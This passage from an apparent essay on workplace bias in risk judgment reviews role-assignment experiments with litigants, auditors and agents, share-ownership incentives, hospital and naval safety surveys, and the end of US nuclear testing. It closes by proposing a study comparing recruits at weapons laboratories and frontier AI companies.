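Comparisons over time have similar problems. AIWI found more anonymous cases in one year than named ones in nearly a decade, but an anonymous "case" may be a news story with thirty sources or one, and AI companies attract far more reporters than they used to. Fortune (2026) mentions a July 2026 letter about AI's dangers that more than 1,300 staff at frontier companies signed, a hundred times as many as signed Right to Warn two years earlier. Concern has very likely grown, since the models have become more capable and have broken into real systems, but probably not a hundredfold, because the companies employ more people and signing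 is much safer when a thousand colleagues have signed too.

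## Experiments and natural comparisons

Surveys and whistleblowing cases can't easily separate the effect of a job from the kind of person who takes it, but an experiment that assigns people to roles at random can. Although nobody has randomly assigned careers, researchers have often randomly assigned people to sides in experiments on lawsuits and company valuations.

### Taking a side before reading the evidence

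For *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and three colleagues used a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Each participant played either the motorcyclist or the driver, and everyone read the same 27 pages of testimony. Before negotiating a settlement, they guessed how much a judge who had read the same material awarded. They earned a small bonus if their guess was within $5,000 of the actual award, $30,560.

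Half of the participants learned their side before they read the testimony, while the others read it and guessed the judge's award before learning theirs. In the first group, those playing the motorcyclist expected the judge to award about $18,500 more than those playing the driver did. In the second group the gap was about $7,000, which must have been chance, because these people didn't yet know which side they were on. Among pairs who knew their sides from the start, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of the others.

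The result seems solid. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes a 1993 experiment with the same case and 160 students, in which the gap was $14,527. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports largely similar results from repeating the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory.

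Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. People who already have a side give more weight to the passages that help it, while those who form a neutral estimate before being given a side apparently find it harder to change that estimate.

If this applies to engineers, their judgment of a hazard depends partly on whether they learn about it before or after taking the job. An AI researcher can read years of published argument about the dangers of AI before applying, but a warhead designer can't see the secret details of a warhead until they have the job and a clearance. That would make weapons recruits more prone to interpret the evidence in their employer's favor, although an afternoon of role-play is very different from a career.

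The bias also appears quickly. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued a real insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court. Most got their roles at random, less than 40 minutes before he asked who would win. More than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the other side. The share among students who had played judges was in between. In two of the semesters, half the class also saw a reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer", which made no detectable difference.

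Spamann points out that practicing lawyers also favor their own side when they predict a result, but that they may have chosen the side because they believed in it. His students didn't choose their sides, so their roles must have caused the difference. If two groups give different odds for the same event, at least one is wrong, but the experiment can't show which. Similarly, if a job at a weapons laboratory made people less worried, they might have been too worried before.

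### Auditors and hired agents

To test whether students might grow out of this bias with professional experience, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, recruited 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. The researchers told half of them to imagine that the company in each case had hired them as its auditor, and the other half to imagine that they worked for an outsider considering investing in it.

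The company's auditors approved its accounts 29 percent of the time and the investor's auditors 21 percent of the time, a modest difference of about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals typically vary). The auditors had reasons to be on their guard. All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction, and their consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias". When the researchers asked for the correct accounting figures, the two groups' answers differed in the same direction, but that difference could be due to chance.

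In a second experiment, 112 paid volunteers in groups of four played the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if the estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' agents still put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. This gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, roughly three times the effect on the auditors' approvals.

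The agents knew that their role had affected them but had little idea how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. An engineer who says "of course I'm a bit biased" may also be underestimating the bias.

How the agents were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates. Some got a fixed fee, some got more if their client did well, and some hoped for a bonus that the client could award afterward. But each combination of side and pay had only about nine agents, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a third experiment every agent got a fixed fee, and the sellers' agents still valued the company at $16.5 million and the buyers' agents at $11.3 million, so working for a client was apparently enough to shift their estimates.

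### What reduces the bias

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses of their own side before predicting the award. Listing weaknesses reduced the gap between the two sides' predictions from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35 to 4 percent. Warning people about the bias had not helped in the researchers' earlier work, because people expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

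The remedy may be weaker outside a classroom. Stark and Milyavsky report that researchers who tried it on practicing lawyers with real cases could not reproduce the effect, and suspected that the lawyers were too invested in winning. Still, a safety review that requires engineers to write down how their own design could fail takes little effort, and probably works better than telling them to be objective.

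In Stark and Milyavsky's own experiment, with 468 law students, the bias was stronger in people who disliked ambiguity and wanted a definite answer. A workplace may therefore affect some recruits more than others, even if it treats them identically. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in the students' predictions of what the judge would award, but not in their judgments of what was fair.

Belonging to a group can also counteract the bias. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* reports that people playing auditors lost their bias when they belonged to a group that socially pressured them to conform to its goals. A safety team with strong standards of its own may therefore reduce its members' bias, but a team that has adopted the company's goals might strengthen it.

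All of these experiments were short and involved little money. In *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the economist David Autor lists inexperience, low stakes and demand effects among his doubts about the bargaining studies. Demand effects occur when participants guess what the experimenter hopes to find and go along with it.

### What shares might add

Staff at AI companies have much more money at stake. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion in shares at a $500 billion valuation. Anthropic also pays its staff partly in shares, and in October 2026 it filed to list them on the stock market.

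Suppose an engineer owns $1 million in shares, and delaying a new model would cut the share price by 5 percent. If the engineer said the model wasn't safe and was believed, the delay would cost the engineer $50,000 on paper. In the second experiment by Moore and colleagues, a $1 million change in the price changed the pay of agents with a stake in the sale by 50 cents, so the results can't show how $50,000 would affect someone's judgment.

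Offering people money to be accurate doesn't seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment in which students playing prosecutors and defense lawyers could win 100 euros for predicting a court's ruling, but still favored their own side. An engineer might therefore remain biased after giving up their shares, and a warhead designer might be biased even though the laboratory has no shares to give.

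Owning shares could also make people more worried about some dangers. An accident that made the news a week after a release would lower the share price, so a shareholder has good reason to fear it. A danger that takes ten years to appear, or that nobody could trace to one company, would hardly affect the price. If owning shares distorts engineers' judgment, it probably does so most for dangers of that kind.

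A stock listing could make staff either more or less willing to call a model unsafe. Before a listing, employees can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. Afterward, once a waiting period of perhaps six months has passed, they can sell much more freely, and an engineer who has sold has less to lose by calling a model unsafe. But because the share price then changes every day, staff can also see at once how much money they lose after a bad safety report. Employees can also give up shares by pledging them to charity, and Anthropic has offered to match those pledges. Someone who has pledged shares won't get richer if their price rises, but may still want the charity to have the money.

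The listing would be a good opportunity to find out. Researchers could ask the same employees about the same dangers before the waiting period ended and again once they were free to sell their shares, and compare those who sold with those who didn't.

### Hospital staff and naval aviators

Giving the same questionnaire to two dangerous industries is hard because the questions have to make sense in both. In the closest example, David Gaba and colleagues (2003) compared American hospitals with the US Navy. They used 23 similar questions in separate surveys of staff at 15 hospitals and aviators in 226 squadrons. For each question, they defined a "problematic" answer as one that suggested the workplace lacked a climate of safety.

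| Group | Problematic answers | Equivalent out of 23 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Naval aviators | 5.6% | 1.3 |
| All hospital staff | 17.5% | 4.0 |
| Hospital staff in high-hazard areas | 20.9% | 4.8 |

On some questions, hospital workers were up to 12 times as likely as aviators to give the problematic answer. Gaba and colleagues attributed the gap to differences in how the two kinds of organization work. Military aviation, for example, has trained accident investigators and encourages anonymous reports, whereas hospitals investigate their mistakes much less consistently. The researchers regarded naval aviation as a high-reliability organization and thought that hospitals might need substantial changes to become one.

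Other explanations are possible. The Navy selects its pilots carefully, and pilots, unlike surgeons, may die if they ignore a fault. Officers may also be less willing than nurses to criticize their organization in a survey. A larger survey in 2007 again found a much better safety climate among the aviators, but 82 percent of them responded, compared with only 41 percent of staff at the main group of hospitals.

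Differences within the hospitals are harder to attribute to the Navy's recruitment. The patient-safety foundation APSF (2003) reported that clinicians gave more pessimistic answers than other staff, and that nurses were the most pessimistic clinicians. The operating room and the emergency department, where safety culture ought to be strongest, did worse than the hospitals as a whole. This fits MacKenzie's claim that the people who do the work have more doubts than those who manage it. Another explanation might be that staff in those departments see more go wrong.

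The questions were about the organization, but a pilot can trust the squadron completely and still be terrified of landing on a carrier at night. A comparison of weapons and AI staff would need questions about both their trust in the organization and how dangerous they think the work is. Most of those staff also don't have the pilot's personal reason to be careful.

### When the explosions stopped

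The United States stopped nuclear testing in September 1992, and the designers at Los Alamos had no say in the decision. If Gusterson's account is right, they should have lost some of their confidence, but they still had to certify every year that the weapons would work.

McNamara found that people at Los Alamos had begun to talk about their weapons differently. In program documents from 1995 and 1997, officials used words like "unambiguous" and "robust" about the years of testing, but wrote of atrophy, swelling and embrittlement in the existing stockpile. Until 1992, the government had usually replaced a weapon after 15 to 20 years. After that, those in the stockpile would have to stay in service indefinitely, so their age became a reason to doubt them.

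The designers also had doubts about each other. A senior designer whom McNamara calls Robert told her that the yearly certification was "a paper exercise". He said that doctors have board examinations, but a weapons designer had proved himself by carrying out a nuclear test. He wondered who would certify the next generation of experts.

Tests had never measured how often a stockpiled weapon would fail, because the laboratory didn't explode the same design repeatedly to collect statistics. It mostly tested prototypes, so some of the confidence it lost after 1992 was in its people.

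McNamara's documents are weaker evidence of what staff thought before 1992. Officials wrote them after testing had ended, to explain the expensive program of simulations and experiments that replaced it, so they had a reason to make the testing years sound certain and the present worrying. Interviews with the same designers from before and after testing ended would be much better evidence.

Writing for the Institute for Advanced Study, Gusterson described an even sharper change at Livermore. In the late 1980s the laboratory insisted that it couldn't vouch for aging weapons without tests. Then in May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, called the laboratory directors to a two-day meeting, which went badly for them. On the second afternoon one of them said the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without tests if they got as much money as before. The new program cost $4.5 billion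 a year at first and over $8 billion a year by 2015. Within about a decade the laboratory's position had reversed, and designers told Gusterson they had great confidence in the weapons.

The designers may have become confident because they had learned more from the powerful computers and new experiments that the money paid for. Their confidence therefore doesn't show that the laboratory, like the hired agents, believed whatever it was paid to believe. The results were mixed for a long time. In 2012 the Energy Department complained that shots at Livermore's giant laser were producing less energy than the computer codes had predicted. The laser first produced more fusion energy than it delivered to its target in December 2022, ten years later than a former director had predicted.

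Ray Kidder, a Livermore designer, disagreed with the laboratory both times. In the 1980s he argued that the United States could stop testing if it replaced old weapons with identical copies. When the laboratories chose to modify the weapons as they refurbished them, he objected that the changes were moving them away from the tested designs. He had worked at the same laboratory as his colleagues, so the workplace clearly didn't determine what he thought.

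The end of testing isn't a clean experiment, because too much else changed at the same time. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and in June 1992 the U.S. government had canceled its orders for new nuclear weapons. When one of McNamara's interviewees said, "We're not designers anymore," he could have been lamenting the canceled orders as much as the end of testing.

A comparison with Sandia might have helped, because Sandia also lost new orders but its engineers could still heat a switch until it failed. If confidence had fallen much further at Los Alamos than at Sandia, the end of nuclear testing would be the more likely cause. The 1993–94 survey covered both laboratories, but it began after the last nuclear test, so it cannot measure the change.

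The end of nuclear testing in 1992 seems to have made weapons designers less confident in their craft but no more afraid of the bomb. Neither McNamara nor Gusterson describes them becoming more afraid of an accident or a war.

### A study that could separate the two effects

A direct study would follow four groups: people who take a job at a weapons laboratory, people who turn down an offer from one, and the same two groups for frontier AI companies. Researchers would ask everyone the same questions when the offer arrives and again one, three and five years later. They would keep surveying those who quit, since the most worried people may leave.

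The average answers would then show how much of a difference existed from the start. Suppose these are the ratings of one danger, from 0 to 10:

| Group | At the offer | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the job | 5.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Turned it down | 6.0 | 5.6 | −0.4 |

After three years the two groups are 2.1 points apart. They were already 1.0 apart at the offer, which reflects who chose to join. The other 1.1 points, the extra fall among those who took the job (1.5 − 0.4), are the best estimate of the effect of working there. This estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which could be wrong if, for instance, the people who turned the job down went to work for a critic of the industry.

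Security clearance delays allow a second comparison in weapons programs, between recruits who are still waiting and those who have started work. Both groups chose the same job, but those still waiting haven't yet seen the secrets or worked on a weapon. The wait may last months, often for reasons that have little to do with the recruit's opinions. AI companies have no such delay, but they could let researchers assign some starting dates at random.

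The questions should cover different dangers separately, as the 1993–94 survey did. Staff would rate the chance of a serious accident while their organization makes or tests its product, the chance that someone uses the product to cause mass deaths, and the danger from rival countries or companies. They would also say whether they had kept a safety concern to themselves in the past year. Every question would have to make sense to both a machinist at Pantex and a programmer in San Francisco.

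The researchers could add an assigned-role experiment to the same survey. Everyone would read a fictional report of an ambiguous safety test. Half of those who took the job and half of those who turned it down, chosen at random, would read that the product came from the organization that had offered them the job. The rest would read that it came from a rival. If those who took the job became more forgiving of the organization's product over three years, and those who turned it down did not, that would be good evidence that the workplace affects how people interpret a warning.

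If individual ratings change with a standard deviation of 2 points, the study would need about 2,000 people, 500 in each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point difference between the effects of the two industries at the usual 5 percent significance level. As with a safety-culture survey, an outside body would have to hold the answers.

Researchers should include a few questions whose answers they can check later, such as how many safety incidents of a defined kind an organization will report in the next year. When staff become less worried after joining, they have probably learned something if their forecasts have also become more accurate, but the job has probably biased them if their forecasts have got worse.
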